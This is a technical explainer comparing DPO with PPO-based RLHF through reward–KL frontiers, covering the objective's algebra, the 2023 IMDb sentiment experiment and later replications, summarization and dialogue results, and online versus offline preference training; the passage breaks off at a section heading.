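# Reward versus KL divergence: comparing DPO with PPO-based RLHF

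## Reward, KL divergence and the frontier between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people rate its answers more highly, after the model has learned to write by predicting large amounts of text. This training also moves the model away from where it started, and a model that moves too far can lose abilities and variety. Researchers track the improvement with a reward, a number that scores each answer, and the movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A reward–KL frontier is a plot of the highest reward reached at each level of divergence.

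Such plots have become a common way to compare training methods, particularly Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). PPO is a general reinforcement-learning algorithm and was for some years the usual choice for RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO, which uses no reinforcement learning, and reported a better frontier for it than for PPO on a task of writing positive movie reviews. How much that result shows depends on what a frontier is, and a little algebra answers much of that question.

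### Preference pairs, the reward model and the objective

Tuning normally starts from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which developers have trained further on good examples of the task. This model is also the reference policy, π_ref, against which the tuned model is measured. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, here a model choosing words.) The developers give the SFT model a prompt x, collect two responses and ask a person which is better. This produces a preference pair, made up of the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l.

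To turn comparisons into scores, most work uses the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and a person picks y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, people pick each response half the time; if y₁'s reward is higher by 2, they pick y₁ about 88% of the time. A reward model is a neural network, often the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, trained to maximize the probability of the choices people made. Because the predictions depend only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, adding a constant to the reward of every response to that prompt doesn't change them, a fact that DPO uses.

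With a reward in hand, the usual goal is to find the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over prompts and over the responses that π writes. The second penalizes divergence from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and an unpenalized model tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), a work of decision theory, treats the corresponding coefficient as an exchange rate between information and utility. β can be read the same way, as the extra reward needed to justify one more unit of divergence.

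A model generates a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is therefore a sum over tokens. Sequence-level KL, the realized KL of a trained model, is the average of that sum over responses sampled from π. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits, and it grows with response length. A drift of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over a 100-token answer and 10 nats over a 500-token one, so KL values from tasks with different answer lengths are not directly comparable.

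### How PPO and DPO pursue the objective

In each round of PPO, the current model writes responses to a new batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The training code then subtracts a penalty from the score, equal to β times the log-ratio between the current model and the reference. PPO raises the probability of choices that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest, in small steps. The expected score comes from a value function, which training has to learn alongside the policy. This is online training, because the model always learns from text it has just written. Many implementations also adjust β during training to keep the KL near a chosen target, a practice that *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) traces to earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues.

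DPO starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution. For a given β, the optimal policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal model multiplies each response's probability under the reference by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. With a large β the model stays close to the reference, and lowering β shifts probability strongly towards high-reward responses. Z(x) is infeasible to compute for a language model because it sums over every possible response, so the formula can't be used directly to produce the optimal model.

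Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Put that into the Bradley–Terry model and Z(x) drops out, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Replacing π* with the model in training, π, leaves a loss that needs only the pairs and two models' probabilities:

L_DPO = − log σ( β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

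averaged over all the pairs. This is an ordinary classification loss. Its gradient raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more force on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The model does the reward model's job as well, since β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward. Training reads a fixed set of responses, which makes it offline. It never samples from π either, so nothing in the procedure measures KL(π‖π_ref) while it runs. The realized KL of a DPO model is something one finds out afterwards.

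### The ceiling

Both methods thus aim at the same target, and there is an exact account of what it costs to miss it. Take any policy π at all, write the reward as β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z as above, and subtract the penalty β log(π/π_ref). The reference cancels, and averaging over the responses of π gives

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses this identity to treat training as matching the distribution π*. The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second, −β·KL(π‖π*), is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and every other policy scores β·KL(π‖π*) lower on the penalized objective. The identity holds for each prompt, and it also holds on average over prompts that share one β.

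As β grows very large, π* approaches the reference policy, which has zero KL and the reference's average reward. As β falls, π* moves to higher KL and higher reward, tracing a curve. No policy can lie above this curve, because a policy with the same KL as some π* and more reward would have a higher penalized objective than π* at that β, which the identity rules out.

The slope of the curve follows from two derivatives with respect to t = 1/β. As t increases, the average reward of π* grows at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under π*. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) shows that the KL grows at t times that variance. Dividing the first rate by the second cancels the variance and leaves 1/t, so at each point on the curve, reward rises by β units per additional nat of KL. Since β falls as the KL grows, the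 curve starts steep and flattens out.

The shortfall identity also gives the vertical distance from a trained model π to the curve. If π* is the optimal policy with the same realized KL as π, the two KL penalties cancel, and π's reward is lower by β·KL(π‖π*), where β is the slope of the curve at that point. If DPO plots above PPO at some KL under the same reward function, DPO is closer to the curve, which is the upper limit for both methods.

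*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows how to estimate the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence before any training. The method samples many responses per prompt from the reference model, scores them, and reweights them by exp(r/β) for a range of β values. About a thousand responses per prompt were enough in most cases, but small β needs more because a few high-reward samples then carry nearly all the weight. In tests on Reddit summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model and on safety with a 7-billion-parameter model, best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, lay on or close to this estimated frontier. PPO and GRPO, a PPO variant common in reasoning training, stayed well below it at every KL tested, even though the plot showed the best run from an extensive hyperparameter sweep.

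That study excluded DPO on the ground that DPO uses no explicit reward model, so it shows that a higher reward than PPO's is possible at the same KL, but not whether DPO achieves one. There is a little evidence on DPO from a three-seed experiment by Choi and colleagues. They trained a model with DPO by adjusting only small add-on matrices (LoRA), and it achieved about half the gain of the ideal tilt at the same KL. The two studies differ in model, task and KL range, so they do not support a comparison of the methods, but they suggest that neither method reaches the maximum reward for its KL by default.

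Part of the gap to the ceiling may be impossible for any optimizer to close, because the ceiling is the best that any probability distribution could do and a particular network may be unable to represent π*. Dymetman gives a small example with strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, in which a string scores 1 if its first and last symbols match. The policy conditions only on the previous symbol, so it cannot use the first symbol when choosing the last. The ideal policy spreads its probability over all nine matching strings. At β = 0.2, the best restricted policy found put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, the strings it can produce by copying the previous symbol. Poor optimization can also cause a gap, and a point on a plot does not show which cause is responsible.

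### A toy case

Suppose the reward is either 0 or 1, and half of the reference's responses score 1. This is a toy, with no language model behind it, but the whole frontier then has a simple formula. If p is the share of the reference's responses that score 1 and m is the mean reward one wants, Dymetman's result for the cheapest KL is

KL = m ln(m/p) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − p))

With p = 0.5 it gives these values:

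| Mean reward | Lowest possible KL (nats) | β at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 1.00 | 0.69 (ln 2) | 0 (in the limit) |

The first 0.40 of reward gain requires 0.37 nats of KL divergence, and the last 0.10 requires another 0.33. The curve is flat beyond ln 2 nats because the policy at that point is the reference policy with its failures removed, so its reward cannot increase further.

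A policy can reach perfect reward with a higher KL than necessary. Suppose it always writes the same successful response, to which the reference gave a probability of one in a thousand. Its mean reward is still 1.00, but its KL is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, ten times the minimum for perfect reward. Reward alone does not distinguish this policy from one with the minimum KL.

A less extreme example is a policy with a mean reward of 0.90 at 0.50 nats. The maximum reward at 0.50 nats is about 0.95, so the policy falls short by 0.05. Dividing this shortfall by the frontier's slope there, about a third, puts the policy roughly 0.15 nats from π*. Measured at equal reward instead, the gap is 0.13 nats, because the frontier reaches 0.90 at 0.37 nats.

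### Why the same β can give different KL

Comparing the rewards of two methods at the same β can mislead, for example when the methods start from different reference models. In the toy case with β = 0.46, a reference that succeeds half the time leads to an optimum with mean reward 0.90 and a KL of 0.37 nats. At the same β, a reference that succeeds one time in ten leads to an optimum with mean reward 0.50 and a KL of 0.51 nats. Dymetman concludes that using a fixed β across different starting models mixes up the strength of the tuning with the strength of the model.

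The KL also depends on the scale of the reward. Reward and β enter π* only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. When tuning changes the model only slightly, the KL of π* is approximately the variance of the reward divided by 2β², which follows from derivatives given by Choi and colleagues. A reward model whose scores are spread twice as widely therefore produces about four times the KL at the same β. Trained reward models differ in spread, and DPO has no separate reward model, only an implicit reward whose scale is tied to β.

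Training also affects the KL that a given β produces. These formulas all describe π*, but practical algorithms optimize surrogates for the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out for PPO and GRPO. A run that stops early, or that drifts in ways the penalty does not catch, can end at a KL very different from that of π*. PPO applies β to the penalty inside the reward, while DPO applies it to the policy's own log-ratio. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that these are two ends of a range of arrangements with the same ideal solution. They may still behave differently on a real network. For all these reasons, the horizontal axis of a frontier plot shows the realized KL rather than β.

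### How a frontier plot is made

To trace the frontier, Rafailov and colleagues trained each method several times, each time with a different setting for how conservative it should be. They used a target KL of 3, 6, 9 or 12 for PPO and a β of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5 for DPO. With the other baselines, the sweep came to 22 runs. After every 100 training steps, they had each model answer a set of test prompts and recorded its average reward and its average sequence-level KL from the reference. Each checkpoint, including those from the middle of a run, is one point on a plot of reward against KL, and the upper-left edge of a method's points is its empirical frontier.

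That empirical frontier depends on the sweep that produced it. A method with badly chosen settings, or with few runs in some range of KL, will show a lower frontier than it could reach, whereas the theoretical ceiling depends only on the reference policy and the reward. A plot with only the two empirical frontiers shows the gap between the methods as they were run, but not how much further either could have gone.

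The ceiling argument holds for one reward at a time, so it matters which reward is on the vertical axis. Rafailov and colleagues could use the true reward because a sentiment classifier had generated the preferences. In most applications, the model trains against a learned proxy reward, while the evaluation uses a gold reward, some measure closer to the truth. A policy on the proxy frontier may lie well below the gold frontier. If training goes on long enough, the policy's gold reward can fall while the proxy objective keeps improving, which is known as over-optimization.

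## The case for DPO: the 2023 sentiment experiment

The movie-review experiment is the main evidence that DPO has the better reward-KL frontier. Rafailov and colleagues first gave a theoretical reason to expect PPO to struggle, even with a perfect reward.

### Why PPO might miss a target that both methods share

DPO and PPO have the same optimal policy π*, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses no generality by not having a separate reward model. Reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same human choices and lead to the same π*. In each family of such functions, DPO can express exactly one as β log(π/π_ref), the one for which the normalizer Z(x) equals 1. So any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to some policy, which a DPO model with enough capacity could in principle represent.

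PPO has to cope with Z(x) by other means. Maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π*), which makes the full score of a response

r(x, y) − β log Z(x) − β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

The middle term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change which policy is best, but it does affect the noise in training. Suppose the policy has already reached π*. The full score is then zero for every response, so training doesn't change the policy. Without the middle term, every response scores β log Z(x), and training pushes all the sampled responses in the same direction. These pushes cancel out over many samples but not exactly within a single batch, so the policy moves even though it is already optimal.

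PPO usually uses its value function in place of the missing log Z(x) term, but Rafailov and colleagues note that a value function can be hard to train. Some earlier work instead subtracted the reward of a human-written answer, which in effect estimates the term from a single sample. DPO needs no baseline because log Z(x) cancels within each preference pair.

This is a good reason to expect PPO training to be noisier, but it doesn't show that DPO will end up closer to π*, because the equivalence applies only to the ideal solution. DPO's loss covers only the responses in its dataset, and experiments are needed to show whether this weakness or PPO's noisier training does more harm.

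### The sentiment task

Each prompt was the first 2 to 8 tokens of a movie review from the IMDb dataset, and the model had to continue it with positive sentiment. Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews to get the reference policy. (They describe this as training until convergence in the main text, but as one epoch on a subset of the data in the appendix.) The true reward came from a public classifier built on the language model RoBERTa-large. They chose these larger models because the default ones produced poor text and somewhat inaccurate rewards.

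The reference policy then wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts, and the classifier scored all 100,000. The authors formed the six possible pairs within each set of four and marked the higher-scoring text as preferred, which gave 150,000 pairs. DPO trained directly on these pairs. For ordinary PPO, the authors used them to train a reward model, starting from GPT-2-large, for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy.

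| Method | Training signal | What changed between runs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | The pairs | β = 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 |
| PPO | A reward model learned from the pairs | Target KL = 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| PPO-GT, off the shelf | The classifier's own score | Target KL, as for PPO |
| PPO-GT, modified | The classifier's score, normalized | Target KL, as for PPO |
| Unlikelihood | The pairs, with no reference policy in the loss | Weight on the rejected text = 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 |
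| Preferred-FT | The preferred texts only | Random seed |

Only four of the 22 training runs used DPO. The authors mention random seeds only for Preferred-FT, which is supervised training on the preferred texts, so each DPO and PPO setting appears to have had a single run.

The unlikelihood baseline raises the probability of preferred texts and lowers that of rejected ones. It lacks DPO's weighting, which shrinks the updates from pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Without that weighting, training can keep lowering the probability of rejected texts indefinitely. On summarization, the method produced long strings of a single repeated word, and the authors left it out of the later experiments.

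*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) had already used target KLs of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and infinity for PPO on IMDb, with GPT-2, prompts of up to 64 tokens and continuations of 48. The finite targets are probably per-token values, so they are not as strict as they look beside the DPO experiment's 3 to 12. At 0.1 nats per token, a 48-token continuation would have a KL of 4.8 nats, which is within that range.

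The PPO sweep varies the target KL, while the DPO sweep varies β by a factor of 100, so one method may have several runs in a range of KL where the other has none.

DPO came out well ahead, with the highest expected reward of any method in the sweep at every level of KL. Rafailov and colleagues describe its trade-off as strictly dominating PPO's. They published the frontier as a plot without a table of values, so the result shows the order of the methods but not the exact gap at any given KL.

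### What it means that DPO beat PPO-GT

DPO outperformed PPO-GT, which was trained against the same classifier that scored the test and so had no reward-learning error. A bad reward model could explain why ordinary PPO would lose to DPO, but it cannot explain PPO-GT's lower score.

GPT-2-large's capacity doesn't explain PPO-GT's lower reward. The DPO model is also a GPT-2-large with the same starting weights, and it reached more reward at the same KL, so better weights exist and PPO-GT failed to find them. In Dymetman's toy example, by contrast, the restricted policies fell short of the ceiling because they couldn't represent the better policy. The remaining explanation is optimization in the broad sense, which includes noisy gradients, a poor value function, badly chosen step sizes, and a KL penalty that settles at the wrong strength.

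Noise from the missing log Z(x) term would be a weakness of the PPO algorithm, whereas a bad learning rate would be a weakness of the particular run. Rafailov and colleagues tried to rule out the second kind of weakness by running two versions of PPO-GT. One came from an existing software library and used its standard hyperparameters. The other used normalized rewards, further hyperparameter tuning and, according to the appendix, 1,024 responses per PPO step. They used the same improvements for PPO with the learned reward. The second implementation makes the comparison stronger, but the team that ran both was mainly interested in DPO, and later experiments that tuned PPO harder are needed to judge whether it had its best chance here.

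DPO also won with less information, since it learned only which of two texts scored higher, while PPO-GT got an exact score for each text it wrote. DPO did not have many more scored texts to learn from either. At 1,024 responses per step, PPO would match DPO's 100,000 texts in about 98 steps, around the time of its first evaluation.

The two methods did not optimize exactly the same objective in this experiment. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose with some randomness. If the reward is the classifier's probability, on a scale from 0 to 1, a text scoring 0.9 should beat one scoring 0.1 only about 69% of the time, but here it always won. Pairs labeled this way show the order of the texts but not how far apart their scores are, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the implicit reward gap between them grows. The implicit reward that DPO learned was therefore a stretched version of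 the classifier's score, and the amount of stretching depended on how long training ran.

DPO's β of 0.1 and a PPO penalty of 0.1 therefore did not set the same target in this test. The frontier comparison is still valid because it uses only the realized KL and the true reward. If anything, the mismatch makes PPO-GT's result look worse, because DPO came closer to the ceiling for the classifier's exact score even though only PPO-GT was trained to optimize that score.

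### What favored DPO in this test

In the sentiment experiment, the preference pairs were sampled from the reference policy, π_ref, so the data and the reference matched exactly. This matters because the DPO loss compares the trained policy's probability for each response with π_ref's, and the method's derivation assumes pairs sampled from π_ref. The paper's other tasks lacked this match. The human preferences for summarization were collected on samples from a different, though similarly trained, SFT model, and the dialogue pairs came from an unknown language model. For dialogue, the reference had to be constructed by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, a step the paper recommends for reducing the mismatch. Users who download a public preference dataset are usually in the same position as in the dialogue task.

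Positive sentiment is also easy to learn from pairs. A few words of praise make a review positive whatever the film, so a model can learn one general tilt and apply it to every prompt. DPO had to extrapolate in this way because four samples per prompt from the reference model will rarely include the kind of response the trained model ends up producing. At a KL of 6 nats, the middle of PPO's target range, a typical response from the trained model is about 400 times likelier under that model than under the reference. Extrapolation would be harder for a reward that depends on whether a particular fact is right, because the pairs for one prompt would help much less with the next.

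In the 2023 experiment, the labels were free and had no errors. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study the opposite case, where generating text is cheap and each human label is expensive. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO model falls short of the best penalized objective. Both bounds depend on the choice of pairs through a single matrix, which measures how well the labels determine the parameters that matter. Their designs generate a larger pool of responses and label only the most informative pairs. On IMDb and a dialogue dataset, these designs produced better models than common ways of choosing pairs with the same labeling budget. One of those common methods is to label every pair within a small set, as the 2023 experiment did. With error-free labels, this is partly redundant, since three well-chosen comparisons can fix the order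 of four texts, which determines the other three. DPO's frontier therefore depends on the pairs as well as on β, and the 2023 experiment had as many labels as it could use.

This affects how far we can expect DPO's result to carry over to other tasks, but it doesn't explain why PPO-GT did badly, since an easy reward should help PPO too.

### A second comparison on the same task

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, repeated the comparison a few months later while extending DPO to other penalties. The KL divergence is one of a family called f-divergences. Each member applies a convex function f to the ratio π/π_ref and averages the result over the reference policy's responses:

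D_f(π, π_ref) = E over π_ref of f(π/π_ref)

With f(u) = u log u this gives KL(π‖π_ref), the usual penalty. With f(u) = −log u it gives the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref‖π), which punishes a policy for abandoning things the reference would write. The Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between the two. Wang and colleagues show that for any of these, the reward at the optimum equals β f′(π*/π_ref) plus a constant, where f′ is the derivative of f. The constant cancels within a pair, as it does in DPO, so the loss becomes

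L = − log σ( β f′[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β f′[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Setting f(u) = u log u recovers ordinary DPO. The method works for penalties under which the best policy never gives any response zero probability, and fails for some others, such as total variation distance.

Wang and colleagues again used IMDb, GPT-2-large and the same RoBERTa-based classifier. They ran DPO from the official code, with β fixed at 0.1. They ran two forms of PPO using the public library trlx, training on the classifier's true score with penalty coefficients of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. PPO (reward), the standard form, subtracts the penalty from each response's score. PPO (loss) leaves the score unchanged and minimizes the penalty as a separate term by ordinary gradient descent.

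They needed the second form because the first became unstable with the new penalties. The instability comes from the size of the term that PPO (reward) adds to the score. For text sampled from the policy, that term is a function of t, the ratio π_ref/π. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these sizes, before multiplying by β:

| t = π_ref/π | KL(π‖π_ref) | Jensen–Shannon | KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
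| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 23 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 64 | 461 |

Because the ratio t averages 1 over the policy's own samples, it can reach 100 in at most 1% of them. The value function then has to learn scores that are nearly always modest but occasionally in the hundreds, which is very hard. The terms of the usual KL(π‖π_ref) penalty grow only with the logarithm of t, and Wang and colleagues found that penalty the most stable.

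Both forms of PPO fell below DPO on the plot of reward against divergence across the penalties compared. PPO (loss) beat PPO (reward) for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, for KL(π_ref‖π) and for the α-divergences, a family that runs between the two directions of KL. The paper doesn't claim the same for the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref). The instability therefore explains some of PPO's trouble with the unusual penalties, but little of why it lost to DPO under the usual one, where the training signal was stable. As in the original paper, the frontier is shown in a figure without a table of values.

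Wang and colleagues, a separate group, also ran PPO on the true reward and found that it lost to DPO. But they used the same task, base model and classifier as the 2023 experiment, Rafailov and colleagues' own DPO code, and trlx, the library that Rafailov and colleagues cite for their off-the-shelf PPO-GT. The only PPO setting that Wang and colleagues describe varying is the penalty coefficient. If PPO was commonly mistuned in 2023, both groups probably had the same problem. The sweeps were also uneven, this time in PPO's favor, with four coefficients for PPO and one β for DPO.

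Wang and colleagues also give a reason to care about KL divergence. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, and OpenAI had reported that RLHF made GPT-4's calibration worse. Wang and colleagues prove that tuning can raise the expected calibration error by at most 2√(2·KL), averaged over prompts, so a method that reaches the same reward with less divergence has a tighter bound. The bound is loose in practice. Calibration error can't exceed 1, and the bound reaches 1 when the KL on each prompt is 0.125 nats, far below the range of PPO's KL targets in the sentiment task. Their experiment, on dialogue data with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, is more useful because it showed that calibration error rose during training and that a larger β held it down.

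Another comparison of DPO with PPO, this time on answer quality, used the same Pythia model and PPO (loss). GPT-4 judged the answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended, multi-turn questions, and rated the DPO variants as comparable to PPO and sometimes clearly better. This comparison does not include KL divergence.

### Later runs on the IMDb task

The sentiment task became a standard small test, and later runs slightly complicate the case for DPO. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) traced the frontier again with GPT-2-large and the same classifier, also evaluating every 100 steps. DPO did well, but two variants that control divergence token by token reached higher reward at low KL. These variants also trained on preference pairs, so DPO's frontier was not the best that such methods could achieve on this task.

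*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) followed the 2023 data construction with about a quarter of the data. The measure was the likelihood that a continuation was positive:

| Method | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|
| SFT reference | 89.6 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 91.8 |
| DPO | 95.0 |
| PPO with a pessimistic reward model and no KL penalty | 98.3 |

DPO beat standard PPO here as well, by 3.2 points, but the best score went to a form of PPO with a different reward model and no KL penalty. That is good evidence that PPO can reach high reward on this task. Rewards alone are not enough to compare the methods' reward-KL frontiers, though, because a model trained without the penalty may have moved much further from the reference. The reference also started at 89.6, which leaves little room for any method to stand out.

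### Summarization and dialogue

Rafailov and colleagues ran two larger experiments, but reported win rates instead of reward–KL frontiers because, they explain, the true reward function is unknown in these settings. The summarization result supports the claim that people and GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries. It doesn't measure how far each model had moved from its reference, so it doesn't support the same claim as the sentiment frontier, although the two are often presented together as if it did.

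The summarization task was to condense Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. DPO, PPO and Preferred-FT all started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones at sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely next token. At temperature 0, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO won 57%, its best rate. DPO's best rate was also higher than that of best-of-N sampling. As the temperature rose, DPO's win rate held up much better than PPO's, which could fall to the level of the untuned GPT-J. Rafailov et al. used β = 0.5 for DPO and say they did not meaningfully tune it.

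Sampling temperature cannot replace KL divergence as the axis of comparison. A model sampled at temperature 0.25 is in effect a different policy from the same model sampled at 1, and it has its own KL divergence from the reference policy. A plot of win rate against temperature therefore mixes the effects of training and sampling.

The 2023 DPO paper compares GPT-4's judgments with human ones. Every comparison was against summaries from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. GPT-4 was given two prompts, one that asked only which summary was better and one that also asked about concision.

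| Against PPO at temperature 0 | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | Human raters | Human responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% | 272 |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% | 122 |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% | 199 |

The 58% comes from 272 responses, so its margin of error is about 6 points either way, and somewhat more because more than one person judged some of the pairs. DPO's advantage is probably real but not large. It is about the size of PPO's advantage over the SFT model, which the same raters put at 57%. GPT-4 favored PPO with one prompt and DPO with the other, so the choice of prompt matters as much here as the choice of method. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that the simple prompt led GPT-4 to prefer longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, and it uses the concise prompt for its main results.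 Two humans agreed with each other on the DPO comparison only 65% of the time.

The researchers also tested the same two summarizers outside the training data, on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. Measured against the reference summaries, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26% at temperature 0, and 31% and 23% at temperature 0.25. DPO kept its lead even though PPO had trained on additional unlabeled Reddit prompts, which might have helped it generalize. The sentiment test couldn't provide this evidence in DPO's favor. The comparison still covers only one pair of models on one new dataset, and the researchers call it initial evidence.

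Rafailov and colleagues did not train their own PPO model for the dialogue experiment. They trained Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 170,000 conversations with a preference label on the last reply. For PPO, they tried a model that someone else had trained on this dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia. They then used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, reasoning that both maximize the same reward. DPO matched or exceeded best-of-128, and of the methods they describe as computationally efficient, only DPO improved on the dataset's preferred replies. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-N came close to the estimated ceiling and PPO fell well below it, so the stand-in may well be stronger than the PPO it replaced.

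DPO reached its best dialogue win rate fairly early in training, and the rate then declined slightly. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether the decline was a case of over-optimization but left the question open.

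## The case for online training: more reward at the same KL

Rafailov and colleagues had left open whether over-optimization explained the late decline of their dialogue model. A year later, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) studied over-optimization directly. It compared offline training, which uses a fixed dataset, with online training, which uses responses the model has just written. Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO is an offline method and PPO an online one, but the finding counts only partly against DPO because the experiment tested neither method.

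### One budget and one loss for both arms

Online training takes more computation than offline training, since the model has to write new responses throughout and a second model has to judge them. Tang and colleagues set this difference aside. Following an earlier study of over-optimization by Gao and colleagues, they treated KL divergence from the SFT model as the budget for every method. KL can be measured for any algorithm with any settings, so runs that stay close to the SFT model and runs that move far from it can go on the same plot.

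They also wanted the two arms to differ only in where the responses came from, which ruled out PPO. The team saw no clear way to run it on a fixed dataset, and it would also have brought in a value function. They chose Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with this loss:

L_IPO = ( log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2β) )²

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, while IPO pulls the gap towards a fixed target of 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, which raises the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of about 150. (The paper's main text gives the target as β/2, but its appendix gives 1/(2β), which also fits the stated rule that a larger β regularizes more.) The IPO loss works equally well on pairs from a dataset and on pairs the current policy has just generated. Tang and colleagues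 expect their results to carry over to DPO because the two losses produced similar trade-offs between KL and performance in earlier work.

### The controlled setup

Human raters cannot judge every response from every checkpoint, so the team trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on each dataset's original comparisons and treated its judgments as ground truth. This gold model then relabeled the dataset's pairs, and both arms started from the relabeled pairs.

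| | Offline arm | Online arm |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 770 million parameters, starting from the SFT model | The same |
| Responses | Fixed, from the dataset | Two fresh ones per prompt from the current policy |
| Who picks the winner | The gold model | A 770-million-parameter proxy trained on the gold-labeled pairs |
| Learning rate | 3·10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 3·10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| β | 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 0.1 |
| Training steps | 4,000 or 20,000 | 4,000 |

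The experiments used four datasets: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and Chat Arena comparisons, in which visitors judge two chatbots' answers side by side. The SFT model was trained on both the preferred and rejected responses in all four, so the offline pairs resembled what the reference policy would write. That suits offline training, much as it suited DPO in the sentiment test, where the pairs came from the reference policy itself.

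Quality was the win rate over 2,048 prompts, as judged by the gold model, against a fixed policy. That policy had been trained online against the gold model, an advantage neither arm had. To estimate KL, the team sampled one response to each of 256 training prompts, computed the divergence between the two models' full next-token distributions at every position, and summed these over the response.

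In this design, the online policy gets no extra preference data, because its proxy reward model is trained on the same pairs as the offline policy. Any online advantage must therefore come from how the training method uses those pairs. In games and robotics, by contrast, online reinforcement learning normally has access to the true reward during its interactions, which explains why it can beat offline learning.

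### Hump-shaped curves

In both arms, the win rate rose with KL, peaked and then fell. The online policies generally had a higher win rate at the same KL, and their peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summarization and helpfulness, but smaller at the peaks for Chat Arena and harmlessness. Tang and colleagues call the overall gap statistically significant, but they show it only in plots, so its exact size is hard to state.

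The sweep gave the offline arm an advantage, since it could use up to 18 combinations of settings and the online arm had only one. Earlier work had tuned the online arm's settings extensively on summarization, one of the two tasks with the largest gap. But nobody had tuned them for helpfulness, where the gap was also large, so prior tuning cannot fully explain the gaps.

The best achievable win rate never drops as the KL grows, because each response either beats the opponent's or doesn't, which makes the win rate behave like the 0-or-1 reward in the earlier toy case. A policy on the falling side of the hump has therefore kept moving away from the reference in directions that the gold model does not reward. In the online arm, this is partly because the proxy became less accurate on the policy's responses during training, as those responses drifted away from the pairs the proxy was trained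 on. The offline arm has no proxy, so its errors must come from how the policy generalizes from the pairs.

### The same data in a different order

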